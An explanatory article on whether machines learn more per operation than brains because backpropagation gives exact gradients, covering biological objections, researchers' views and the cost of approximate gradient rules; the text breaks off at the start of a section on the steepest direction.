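# Backpropagation and the brain: do machines learn more per operation because their gradients are exact?

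## What is credit assignment, and why can a computer do it more exactly than a brain?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the numbers passing through it, and training a network means changing its weights. The brain's rough counterparts are synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another. The largest language models have over a trillion weights and a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, according to *Computational Foundations*, a textbook chapter on the arithmetic of deep learning, but nobody knows how comparable a synapse is to a weight.

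When such a network makes a mistake, some of its connections contributed to it more than others. Credit assignment means working out how much each one contributed, so that learning can change it by the right amount. Computers do this with a procedure called backpropagation, which gives an exact answer with little computation. Nobody has shown how a brain could run the same procedure. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning*, Bengio, Lee and colleagues (2015) described finding a version that a brain could run as their main long-term question. Researchers have since proposed many approximate rules that fit biology better.

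### Layers, loss and gradient

Most networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on the connections, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer gives the output. Computing the output from the input in this way is called the forward pass.

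Credit assignment is hard because of the hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The task specifies the correct output but not what each hidden unit should do. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made backpropagation famous, showed why hidden units matter by training a network to detect whether a row of on-off inputs is symmetrical about its midpoint. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so a network can't solve the task by adding up evidence from individual inputs. Their network solved it with just two hidden units, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

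Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. Rumelhart and his co-authors used half the squared difference between the actual and desired output, summed over outputs and examples. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight were changed slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights is the quickest way to reduce the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step many times, computing the gradient on a few examples each time instead of on all of them. So even an exact gradient is exact only for the examples used, and is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole collection.

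### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no extra function at the units:

y = w2 · w1 · x

Let x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3. The hidden unit's value is 2 and the output is 6. If the target is 5, the error is 1 and the loss is ½ · 1² = 0.5.

Backpropagation starts from the error, here 1, and works backward. The connection w2 received a signal of 2 from the hidden unit, so its gradient is the error times that signal, 1 · 2 = 2. The error then passes back through w2 to reach w1, which multiplies it by 3. Since w1 received a signal of 1, its gradient is 3 · 1 = 3. With a step size of 0.01, w1 falls to 1.97 and w2 to 2.98. The output drops from 6 to about 5.87 and the loss from 0.5 to about 0.38.

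The 3 came from w2, a connection further along, so the right change to w1 depends on the value of w2. If w2 were −3, raising w1 would lower the output, so the same error of 1 would require changing w1 in the opposite direction. A computer program can simply read w2 from memory.

Larger networks add only two steps. If a unit applies a function to its sum, backpropagation also multiplies the error by the function's slope at the value the sum had in the forward pass. If a unit feeds several others, backpropagation adds up the errors that come back from all of them.

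### Why the exact answer is cheap

A more obvious way to find a gradient is to nudge each weight in turn and measure how the loss changes. Raising w1 from 2 to 2.01 takes the loss from 0.5 to 0.53045, which gives a slope of 3.045 instead of the true 3. A smaller nudge reduces this error but makes the computer's rounding errors matter more. The larger problem is that a network with n weights needs n + 1 runs, so a model with a trillion weights would need about a trillion runs for a single training step.

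Backpropagation avoids this by reusing work. The errors for one layer summarise everything that the layers below need from the layers above, so the program never has to trace the same path twice. The general result is called the cheap gradient principle. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, computing the entire gradient of a function that a program computes takes a constant multiple of the work of computing the function itself, however many variables there are.

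Backpropagation is a special case of automatic differentiation, a family of techniques for computing derivatives of ordinary computer programs. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report that the backward method always takes less than 6 times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically 2 to 3 times as much. They also timed both methods on a standard test function from physics. With 8 variables, the nudging method took about 7 times as long as evaluating the function, and with 50 variables about 29 times. The backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the function in both cases.

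In neural networks, the research group Epoch AI counts about two operations in the backward pass for each one in the forward pass. On the way back, a typical layer computes the gradient for its own weights and the errors to pass to the layer below, and each takes about as many operations as the layer's forward computation. A full training step therefore takes about as many operations as three forward passes. The first layer has no layer below it, so its ratio of backward to forward operations is one to one. With small batches of examples, updating the weights adds a noticeable share of operations, and the ratio can reach three to one.

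Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University who co-wrote the survey, gave a slightly lower figure when the research analyst Joseph Carlsmith asked him in 2019 how much computing power it would take to match a brain. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* records his best guess that a system that learns needs about twice the computation of one that does not, with automatic differentiation adding a factor of six at worst. He took the factor of two from algorithms built and optimised for machines. It applies to brains only if the brain's own way of learning needs no more computation than those algorithms, which nobody has measured.

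Computing the exact gradient takes extra memory, because the computer has to store values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. In the worst case, this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

### What stands in the way in a brain

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams conceded in 1986 that their procedure, in its form at the time, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after helping discover DNA's structure, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". He also thought it "unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*.

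The objection that has drawn the most attention is the weight transport problem, which *Synaptic Dynamics Realize First-order Adaptive Learning and Weight Symmetry* (2022) credits to a 1987 paper by Stephen Grossberg. In the two-weight network, changing w1 correctly requires information at w1 about the strength of w2. Synapses transmit in one direction, so errors would need separate return connections, each with the same strength as its forward partner. But a neuron receives the output of other neurons without access to the strengths of their synapses. Cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has more two-way connections than chance would produce, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that some pairs of neurons lack the return connection, and that where it exists, the two directions do not match precisely in strength or even in sign.

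Backpropagation also needs a strict alternation between a forward phase and a backward phase. Hinton's slides for a 2014 talk, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, point out that a neuron has to send its activity on the way up and a derivative, which is a different quantity, on the way down. Something would have to keep the two signals apart, and Bengio and his co-authors noted that this requires precise clocking. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) observes that biological circuits, by contrast, run continuously, without clearly separate periods for acting and learning.

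A brain also has to represent the sign of the error. In the example the error was +1, but with a target of 7 it would have been −1, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Dale's law makes this harder because each neuron either excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to, but not both. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, proposed a circuit that carries each error on two channels, one that strengthens synapses and one that weakens them, so that the difference between the two gives the sign. They proved that the scheme reproduces backpropagation's weight change exactly if the forward and backward weights already match. Their learning rule applies the same change to both sets of weights, so weights that match at the start stay matched. A solution to the sign problem can therefore still depend on a solution to weight transport.

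Another obstacle is that each layer has to wait for its error. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, called this backwards locking, meaning that no part of the network can change until everything that depends on it has finished its forward and backward computations. In a 100-layer network, the first layer has to wait while the other 99 compute forward and the errors then come back through all of them. For engineers this is mainly a nuisance when they spread training over many machines, since the whole system then runs at the pace of the slowest. In a brain, new input keeps arriving during the wait, and each synapse would somehow have to keep a record of the activity that the late error refers to.

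Two other objections are common. The first, which looks less serious, is that neurons communicate in spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses, while backpropagation uses smooth values. Hinton suggested treating spikes as noisy samples of an underlying rate, and SGD tolerates noise well as long as the noise does not push consistently in one direction. The second is that backpropagation has to be given the right answer. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told Quanta that the brain has no teacher to tell each neuron in the motor cortex whether to switch on.

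*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of alternatives to backpropagation, treats locality as the binding constraint, meaning that a synapse can change only in response to signals available at that synapse. Weight transport violates locality in space, because the number a synapse needs is stored at another synapse, and backwards locking violates it in time. A computer faces neither limit, because its program can read any weight and any stored value at any time.

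### Learning per example, per operation and per joule

Whether machines learn more efficiently than brains depends on what "efficient" means, and different meanings can give opposite answers.

Learning per example is how much a learner improves for each example it sees. Learning per operation is how much it improves on new data for each arithmetic step used in training, usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations such as additions and multiplications. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula that connects the two. Training operations equal the operations in one forward pass, times one plus the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations, times the number of examples, times the number of times training goes through them.

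Suppose one learner reaches a given accuracy after a million examples, using a billion FLOP for each forward pass and two billion for each backward pass, or 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in total. Another reaches the same accuracy after 100,000 examples but uses a hundred times as much computation on each one, or 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. The second learner needs a tenth as many examples but learns ten times less per operation.

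A brain may well use extra computation to learn more from each experience. Hinton notes in his slides that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or 100,000 synapses for every second of life. "Synapses are much cheaper than training cases", as he put it, so a brain ought to use many operations on each experience. A child who learns a word after hearing it a few times is therefore weak evidence about how much the child's brain learns per operation.

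Learning per joule also depends on the hardware. Moving a training run to a chip that uses half the energy per multiplication doubles the learning per joule but does not change the learning per operation. Comparisons with the brain are further complicated because, as Pearlmutter suggested to Carlsmith, the brain may use some of its energy for maintenance that a computer does not need to do.

Backpropagation's exactness most directly affects how much a system learns per operation. A rule that only approximates the gradient will usually reduce error less directly, so it may need more steps, and therefore more operations, to make the same progress. But each step could also take fewer operations, and the gradient is not necessarily the best guide to what a learner should change. Machines may learn more per operation than brains because their gradients are exact, or brains may use a still unidentified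 method that does as well or better.

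## Who thinks machines learn better than brains, and who thinks brains have a better method?

Some researchers think backpropagation is a better way to learn than whatever brains do. Others think brains approximate it, so the important differences between brains and machines lie outside the learning rule. A third group thinks brains have a better method that nobody has identified. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, argued for years that brains probably compute gradients too. In 2023 he decided that machines are probably the better learners, and he has since allowed that brains might have a faster method.

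### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton's older view rested on how well gradient descent works. Most people in conventional AI had expected a system that started with a billion random weights and learned by gradient descent to get stuck, but it worked, and worked better as it grew. The blog New Savanna (2019) quotes Hinton as saying that this made it far more plausible that the brain also computes the gradient of some objective and changes its synapses to follow it.

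In spring 2023, Geoffrey Hinton was looking for ways to save energy by computing with analog hardware, which, like the brain, uses continuously varying physical quantities instead of exact digits. He came to think that the digital systems he wanted to improve on might already be better than brains. He explained this in October on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). Digital networks, he said, "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights", and are probably a better form of intelligence that could not evolve because it uses too much energy. For 50 years he had thought that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed it.

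He supported this by comparing the biggest chatbots with the human brain. The chatbots had about a hundredth as many connections, yet held far more knowledge. He told the journalist Scott Pelley that this suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces.

Another reason was that digital networks can be copied. Digital computers use a lot of power and need precise manufacturing, but the same network behaves identically on different machines. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, compute their own weight changes, and all apply the average change. People can pass on what they know only by slower means, such as teaching. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, added that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". That comparison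 doesn't include the brain's own procedure, which researchers have not found.

Hinton's later statements are more qualified. In 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that nobody knows how real brains get the signal to strengthen or weaken a connection, according to The Singju Post's transcript. In February 2026 he said on StarTalk, a science talk show, that brains and language models are solving slightly different problems. A language model has few connections and thousands of times more experience than a person, so it has to pack a lot of information into each connection. As he had argued in 2014, a brain has plenty of synapses but little experience, so it has to learn as much as it can from each event. He said backpropagation is very good at packing information into connections, and he gave the difference between the two problems as one reason the brain might not use it (The Singju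 Post, 2026).

In June 2026, Geoffrey Hinton still said on the Big Technology podcast that digital AI has something "much better than our brains". As quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he described the advantage as copying and averaging, and did not mention the quality of the gradient.

### Knowledge per connection is not learning per operation

In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says a chatbot has thousands of times the knowledge and thousands of times the experience of any one person. If both ratios are roughly a thousand, a chatbot with a hundredth of the connections holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, but about the same amount per unit of experience. Neither figure measures learning per operation, which would also require knowing how many operations a brain performs for each experience.

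Even the figure for knowledge per connection is weaker evidence than it looks. Brains use many of their connections for seeing, moving and running a body, while Hinton's comparison mostly covers the kind of knowledge people write down. A learner with connections to spare also has little reason to store as much as possible in each one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with much of what Hinton said at the MIT panel, but he credited the progress of language models mostly to data. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. On that account, a language model knows more than a person mainly because it was trained on more text than a person reads.

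Running many copies of a network does not raise learning per operation. If a thousand copies each process a batch of examples and average their weight changes, the result is the same as if one computer had processed all thousand batches before taking a step. The total arithmetic is also the same, or slightly more once the copies have to communicate. Copying saves time, so the network can learn from far more data in a year than any person could see. A cruder learning rule could also be run this way, as long as it ran on identical digital machines. Copying is a strong argument that machines can end up knowing more than people, but that argument is separate from the one about exact gradients.

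### Brains as approximate gradient followers

Hinton still thinks the brain may follow a gradient. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that at a very abstract level brains and language models probably learn in similar ways. Learning in either requires information about whether to increase or decrease the strength of each connection, and the brain may get that information by a route other than backpropagation. He said the most important open question in neuroscience is probably how similar the two are.

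On this view, the learning rule explains little of the difference between a person and a machine, and the explanation lies instead in what each has to learn, what it starts with and what it experiences. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, for instance, has proposed that loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, carry error signals close to those of backpropagation. Terrence Sejnowski, who developed an early learning network with Hinton in the 1980s, still tells young readers in *The Power of Learning* (2026) that AI systems learn by mimicking brains. He means a loose resemblance, since he also writes that he and his colleagues are trying to work out how the brain actually learns.

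Hinton argued in 2019 that following a gradient works extremely well in large networks, so evolution had good reason to find some way of doing it. This is still the main support for the view that the brain uses gradients. The main weakness is that nobody has shown how the brain would do this. Hinton told Mounk that there have been many theories of how the cortex might get gradients, some of them moderately plausible, but that none works really well.

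### Brains with something better

Many researchers think brains are still much more efficient than machines. The physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) refers in *Daedalus* to the "many orders of magnitude advantages" that biological intelligence retains over AI, and expects neuroscience to help close the gap. Benjamin Grewe, a neuroscientist in Zurich, told Roger Nickl (2026) in *How AI Can Learn Better* that current AI systems do not learn very efficiently, and he looks to biology for improvements. But the brain's overall efficiency could come from its hardware, from what animals inherit through evolution, or from how they choose what to pay attention to, rather than from a better learning rule.

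Hinton came close to saying that the brain has a better learning rule when Mounk asked whether AI could borrow the brain's way of learning so much from so little data. He said it was possible that the brain gets gradients in a way that is not quite backpropagation and that "might let you learn faster". But he thought a more promising way around the shortage of data was for AI systems to generate their own, as game-playing programs do by playing against themselves.

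Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, now runs Convergent Research. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him how people can do so much more than language models after seeing so much less data. Marblestone said he did not know, and that nobody knows whether the cortex approximates backpropagation. He described one possibility, that it runs "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers, and a more radical one, that any area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model learns mainly to predict the next word, whereas such a cortex could fill in whichever piece was missing. Some researchers think this would take a learning algorithm other than backpropagation.

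Machine learning usually uses simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specific ones, which serve different brain areas and turn on at different stages of development. He relies on a theory by Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains innate responses.

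Marblestone explained the theory with a spider. The steering part of the brain has its own crude vision, and a small dark thing skittering towards the body triggers an unlearned flinch. Part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, then learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex is representing. Because the cortex also represents the word "spider", hearing that there is a spider on one's back comes to trigger the same alarm. Evolution had to supply only the flinch and the predictor, because the link to the word is learned.

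As evidence, Marblestone cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found many more unusual and specialised types in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if evolution had wired up many innate responses one at a time. Patel added that this would help explain how a genome of about three gigabytes can specify a brain, because a loss function takes very little space to write down. These observations suggest which parts of the brain the genome specifies in most detail, but they don't settle which rule changes the synapses in the cortex. An innate signal can indicate that something went wrong without indicating how much each synapse contributed.

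### Four cases, and what each would imply

An argument that circulated in 2018 among people who forecast AI progress was an attempt to draw conclusions from the brain's learning rule without knowing what the rule is. It distinguished between what cells could physically do, what evolution could plausibly have produced under pressures such as limited energy, and what brains actually do. Animals with wheels illustrate the difference between the first two. Nothing in physics obviously rules them out, but a wheel has to turn separately from its axle, and it's hard to see how evolution could produce that in small steps.

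The argument also assumed that if a method was the best available and evolution could have reached it, brains use it. This gives four cases:

| Backpropagation in a brain is... | What would follow about the method | What would follow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| impossible for cells | Little, because evolution never had the option | Unclear |
| possible, but not something evolution could plausibly reach | Little, for the same reason | Unclear |
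| plausible, but not what brains use | Evolution found something better | Human-level AI probably needs a major discovery and is further away |
| what brains actually use | Evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution | AI is on the right track and human-level AI is closer |

Hinton's statements are hard to fit into this table. In an interview published by AIhub, he reasoned that if a stem cell can turn into an eyeball or a tooth, cells can surely be made to do backpropagation. He then said he was beginning to think the brain probably doesn't use it. Together, these remarks point to the third row, where brains have something better, but in 2023 he concluded that machines have something better.

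These views are compatible if the best learning method for a brain can differ from the best one for a machine. A brain uses little energy, has many connections and sees comparatively little data. A different method could have evolved because it suits those conditions, while backpropagation remains the better choice for a machine with few connections and trillions of examples. Machines have also improved greatly with backpropagation since 2018, which counts against the forecast in the third row. Discovering a better method in the brain would no longer show that progress in AI depends on having one.

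Another objection is that the table covers the wrong question. The forecast depends on whether the brain follows a gradient at all, and backpropagation is only one way to compute a gradient. A network of cells that all work at once might well use a different procedure from a computer that carries out instructions in sequence.

The two-weight network from the previous section shows what such a procedure could look like. Write s for the rate at which the loss changes when a unit's value rises. For the output unit, s is the error. For the hidden unit, it is the output unit's s multiplied by the weight between them:

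s_output = 1

s_hidden = 3 · s_output

A larger network has one such equation for each unit, and computing the gradient mostly means solving them. Backpropagation starts with the output and works backward, so it solves each equation once. Alternatively, all units could start with s = 0 and repeatedly recompute their values at the same time. In the smaller network, the output unit has 1 after one round and the hidden unit still has 0. After two rounds the hidden unit has 3, the exact value, without the units being updated in backward order.

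This takes extra arithmetic, because a 100-layer network would need about 100 rounds, each taking about as much work as one complete backward sweep. So a brain could have an exact gradient and still learn much less per operation than a computer does. The objection is right that the brain doesn't need backpropagation's strict order of steps, but the weight transport problem remains. The 3 in the second equation is still the strength of a different connection. A cell without access to that number would have to estimate its effect, for instance by varying the hidden unit's activity and measuring the change in error, which takes many trials in a large network.

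### What the failure of brain-like rules shows

Much of the case that machines learn better than brains is inferred from experiments in which researchers tried many learning rules a brain could plausibly run and found that they do worse than backpropagation on large tasks. But the results would be the same if researchers had tried the wrong rules, or if brains do have a weaker rule and make up for it in other ways.

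How much the failures should count depends on how good the search has been. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that brains have a learning rule as good as backpropagation. If researchers had a 20% chance of finding such a rule by now, assuming it exists, their failure lowers that probability to about 44%. If they had a 90% chance, it drops to about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but Hinton and his critics disagree partly about how likely researchers were to find the rule. That chance may be low, because engineers have spent decades refining network designs, data and settings that work well with backpropagation, and a new rule usually has to compete using them.

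Researchers could record how an animal's synapses change as it learns and compare the changes with those that backpropagation would make in a model of the same circuit. A close match would suggest that brains approximate the gradient. A poor match would be ambiguous, because the brain's rule could be either better or worse than gradient descent. To find out which, researchers would also have to measure how fast the animal learns, and how many operations its brain uses, on a task for which neither evolution nor earlier experience had prepared it.

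The best evidence that researchers have tried the wrong rules would be a working rule that uses only signals available at each synapse and matches backpropagation on a large task with no more operations. This would show that such a rule is possible, but not that brains use it. Recordings could speed up the search if they revealed a regular pattern of synaptic change that no existing rule predicts.

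Computer experiments are an easier way to test whether brains make up for a weaker learning rule in other ways. Possible ways include the evolved wiring that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador emphasises, the specialised loss functions that Marblestone proposes, a large surplus of connections, and extra computation on each experience. Hinton attributes much of how quickly people pick up new tasks to how much they already know. An experimenter could give these advantages to a network with a brain-like learning rule and measure how much it improves.

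The experiment would need a second network that has the same advantages but learns by backpropagation. If the advantages improved both networks equally, they would help explain why people learn well, but the brain-like rule would still be weaker. If the gap shrank or disappeared, a weaker rule would do little harm under the conditions in which brains learn, and its poor results on the usual benchmarks would be weak evidence about brains.

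## How much is an exact gradient worth?

The benefit of an exact gradient depends on how inaccurate the alternatives are. Researchers usually measure this by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between a learning rule's weight change and the one backpropagation would make. The alignment is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, even a small step increases the loss.

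In the two-weight network, the gradient was 3 for w1 and 2 for w2. Suppose a rule has no access to w2, so it sends the error back through a fixed connection of strength 1 instead of 3. It then computes 1 for w1 and 2 for w2, and its alignment is

(1 · 3 + 2 · 2) / (√5 · √13) ≈ 0.87

If the fixed connection happened to have a strength of −1, the alignment would be only 0.12.

### From alignment to progress

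Write |g| for the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Assume the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most L for each unit of distance the weights move. L is the curvature bound. If a rule moves the weights a distance d in a direction with alignment c, the loss falls by at least

c · |g| · d − ½ · L · d²

The first term is how far the loss would fall if the slope stayed constant, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. The best distance is d = c · |g| / L, which guarantees a decrease of

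c² · |g|² / (2L)

Backpropagation has an alignment of c = 1. A rule with half that alignment guarantees only a quarter of the progress, because the slope in its direction is half as steep and its step must be half as long. In the two-weight example, an alignment of 0.87 keeps about 75% of the guaranteed progress, and an alignment of 0.12 keeps less than 2%.

A less accurate rule can still learn more per operation than backpropagation if its steps take few enough operations. A backpropagation step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and a third of that goes on passing errors back through the layers. A rule that skipped this part would take two thirds as much computation per step, so it would learn more per operation only if c² were above 2/3, which requires an alignment c above about 0.82. A rule that needed no arithmetic beyond the forward pass would take a third as much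 computation, and would still need an alignment above 0.58.

This calculation assumes that the rule uses its best step size, which depends on an alignment that may be unknown. If the rule instead took a step as long as backpropagation's best step, the guaranteed decrease would be (c − ½) · |g|² / L, which is zero at an alignment of 0.5. The calculation also leaves out the noise from training on a few examples at a time, and it covers only one step, although a rule's alignment can change during training. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, so the loss may fall further if it curves less than L in the rule's direction.

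### Learning by trial and error

The simplest rule with no backward path is weight perturbation, which nudges all the weights at random and measures how the loss changes. It then moves the weights further in the direction of the nudge if the loss fell, or in the opposite direction if it rose. Each synapse needs only its own nudge and one number that all synapses share. In a brain, a chemical signal related to reward could carry that number.

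In the two-weight network, nudging both weights up gives a slope of 3 + 2 = 5, so the rule estimates the gradient as (5, 5). Nudging w1 up and w2 down gives a slope of 3 − 2 = 1 and an estimate of (1, −1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, 2), the exact gradient. Their squared alignments with the exact gradient are 25/26 and 1/26, which average one half.

In a network with N weights, the squared cosine between the gradient and a random direction averages 1/N, because the squared cosines for any N perpendicular directions add up to 1 and each has the same average. Weight perturbation therefore makes about N times less progress per step than backpropagation. Each step takes two forward passes, one with the nudge and one without, which is a third less computation than a backpropagation step. With a million weights, that reduction comes with about a million times less progress.

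Averaging more nudges per step raises the alignment, but each nudge needs its own forward pass. With P nudges, c² is roughly P / (P + N). To make half of backpropagation's progress, the rule therefore needs about as many nudges as there are weights, which takes about as many forward passes as nudging the weights one by one.

Node perturbation nudges the neurons instead of the weights. A weight's gradient is the signal it carried times the error at the receiving neuron. The signal is already available at the synapse, so the method only has to find the error, which is one number per neuron instead of one per weight. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them but only 1,000 receiving neurons.

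Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked out exactly how much estimating the gradient slows learning in a network with one layer of weights that learns to imitate another network. With the best step size for each method, node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower still by a factor equal to the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and 25 outputs, node perturbation is 25 times slower than gradient descent and weight perturbation is 500 times slower. The formulas matched simulations of a network of that size.

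When all three methods used the same very small step size, however, they learned at the same speed. Over many tiny steps, the random parts of the nudges cancel out and only the gradient remains. An exact gradient is valuable mainly because it allows larger steps, so it is less useful to a learner that has to take small steps for some other reason.

They also assumed that inputs vary equally in all directions, which is close to the worst case, and the 2005 journal version warns that the factors are not universal. Perturbing neurons can also lose its advantage over perturbing weights. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) notes that convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, can have more neuron activations than weights because they reuse a small set of weights across a whole picture. The advantage can also disappear in tasks that unfold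 over time, because a neuron's activity keeps changing while a nudge to a weight can stay fixed.

The penalty was large in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, trained a network with one hidden layer and about 80,000 weights. After ten passes through the data, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. Weight perturbation eventually reached about 97%, but it took some 450,000 updates, each on thousands of images, whereas backpropagation's ten passes took 150 updates.

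That is a factor of about 3,000, which is large but well below 80,000. The comparison is rough, because the runs used different settings and ended at slightly different accuracies. The penalty is probably smaller because many weights barely affect the loss, such as those from corner pixels that are almost always dark. Random changes to these weights do little harm, but the formula assumes that the loss curves as sharply in every direction as it does in the sharpest one. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation did worse, reaching only 73.1% after ten passes.

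### Estimating gradients in language models

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) proposed a version of trial and error called the forward gradient, which calculates the exact slope along a random direction in a single forward pass instead of comparing two runs. This removes the error from using a nudge of finite size, and the computer doesn't have to store activity for a backward pass. But the direction is still random, so the 1/N problem remains.

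Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, tested the method on a language model with 16 million weights. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Backpropagation reached 150 and the plain forward gradient 2,885. They then computed the output layer's gradient exactly, which is easy because no layers come after it, and used forward gradients only for the rest of the network. This gave 1,733, worse than the 668 they got by leaving the rest of the network at its random initial weights, because the noisy estimates caused steps that were too large. Cutting the step size for the layers trained with forward gradients to 3% of its former value lowered perplexity to 387.

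Engineers are interested in forward gradients because they use less memory than ordinary backpropagation. But backpropagation can also save memory by recomputing some activity instead of storing it. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared this memory-saving version with forward gradients and trial-and-error methods for adapting trained language models of up to 13 billion weights. Backpropagation used 3.2 to 3.8 times less computation and a similar amount of memory, and the other methods stopped improving before they reached its accuracy. The gap in computation is far smaller than a factor of N partly because the models were already trained and the experiments mostly adjusted small add-on sets of weights.

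Evolution strategies create many randomly altered copies of a network, score each one, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. This estimates a gradient, and the calculation is nearly the same as averaging many weight perturbations.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made large populations practical by building each alteration to a table of weights from one random column and one random row. A 4,096 by 4,096 table then needs about 8,000 random numbers instead of 17 million. They trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. It predicted new text better than one trained by backpropagation with plain SGD on batches of the same size, but its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models had different designs, and plain SGD is a weak baseline for language models.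 Still, the result shows that extra computation can make up for a poor estimate of the gradient, so that a learner gets more from each example while learning less per operation.

One result seems to contradict the 1/N argument. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of trained language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies per step. On a task that required combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, a 7-billion-weight model went from 31.2% to 66.8% accuracy. The best reinforcement learning run, which trained the model with rewards, reached 55.1%. With 30 random directions among 7 billion weights, c² should be about four billionths.

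But reinforcement learning doesn't have an exact gradient for this task either. The model writes a long answer and receives one score at the end, without learning which words helped, so the training method has to estimate the gradient by trying different answers. The models had also learned a great deal by backpropagation beforehand, and many small changes may be enough to bring out an ability they partly have. Training from scratch is harder. When Sarkar and colleagues tried it with a population of two, the model did much worse than with large populations.

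### Averaging removes noise but not bias

An estimate of the gradient can be wrong in two ways. Variance is random scatter around the correct value, as in the estimates (5, 5) and (1, −1) above. Bias is a deviation from the correct value that remains after averaging. A rule that sends the error through a connection of strength 1 instead of 3 computes (1, 2) every time, so averaging a million estimates still gives (1, 2).

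Averaging P independent nudges divides the variance by P. Using more examples per step reduces the variance that comes from the choice of examples, but not the variance from the random nudges. In Inoue's experiment, raising the batch from 4,000 to 10,000 images improved accuracy per update only slightly and made learning slower per pass through the data.

Simplified alterations can also introduce bias. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) constructed a case in which alterations built from one row and one column push the weights away from a solution that ordinary evolution strategies would settle on. To test whether this matters in practice, they averaged 8,192 alterations of 256-weight blocks of a language model and compared the result with backpropagation's gradient. The alignment was between 0.980 and 0.984. Their variance formula implies about 0.98 from noise alone, so there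 was little sign of bias in those blocks.

A biased estimate can still be better than an unbiased one, because progress on a single step depends on how well the estimate aligns with the true gradient, whether the error comes from bias or noise. A fixed guess with an alignment of 0.3 makes more progress than a random direction among a million weights, whose alignment is typically about 0.001. Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues (2023), in *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?*, found that taking the direction from small networks attached to individual layers worked far better than choosing it at random. Measuring the slope in that direction then gives the right sign and step size, even if the guess pointed uphill.

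Most brain-like rules accept some bias in exchange for low variance. Direct feedback alignment, for example, sends the output error to each layer through fixed random connections. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that the correct feedback changes with the network's activity.

### The steepest direction is not the best one

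The gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest at the current weights, but the lowest point may lie in a very different direction. Take a loss with two weights, a and b:

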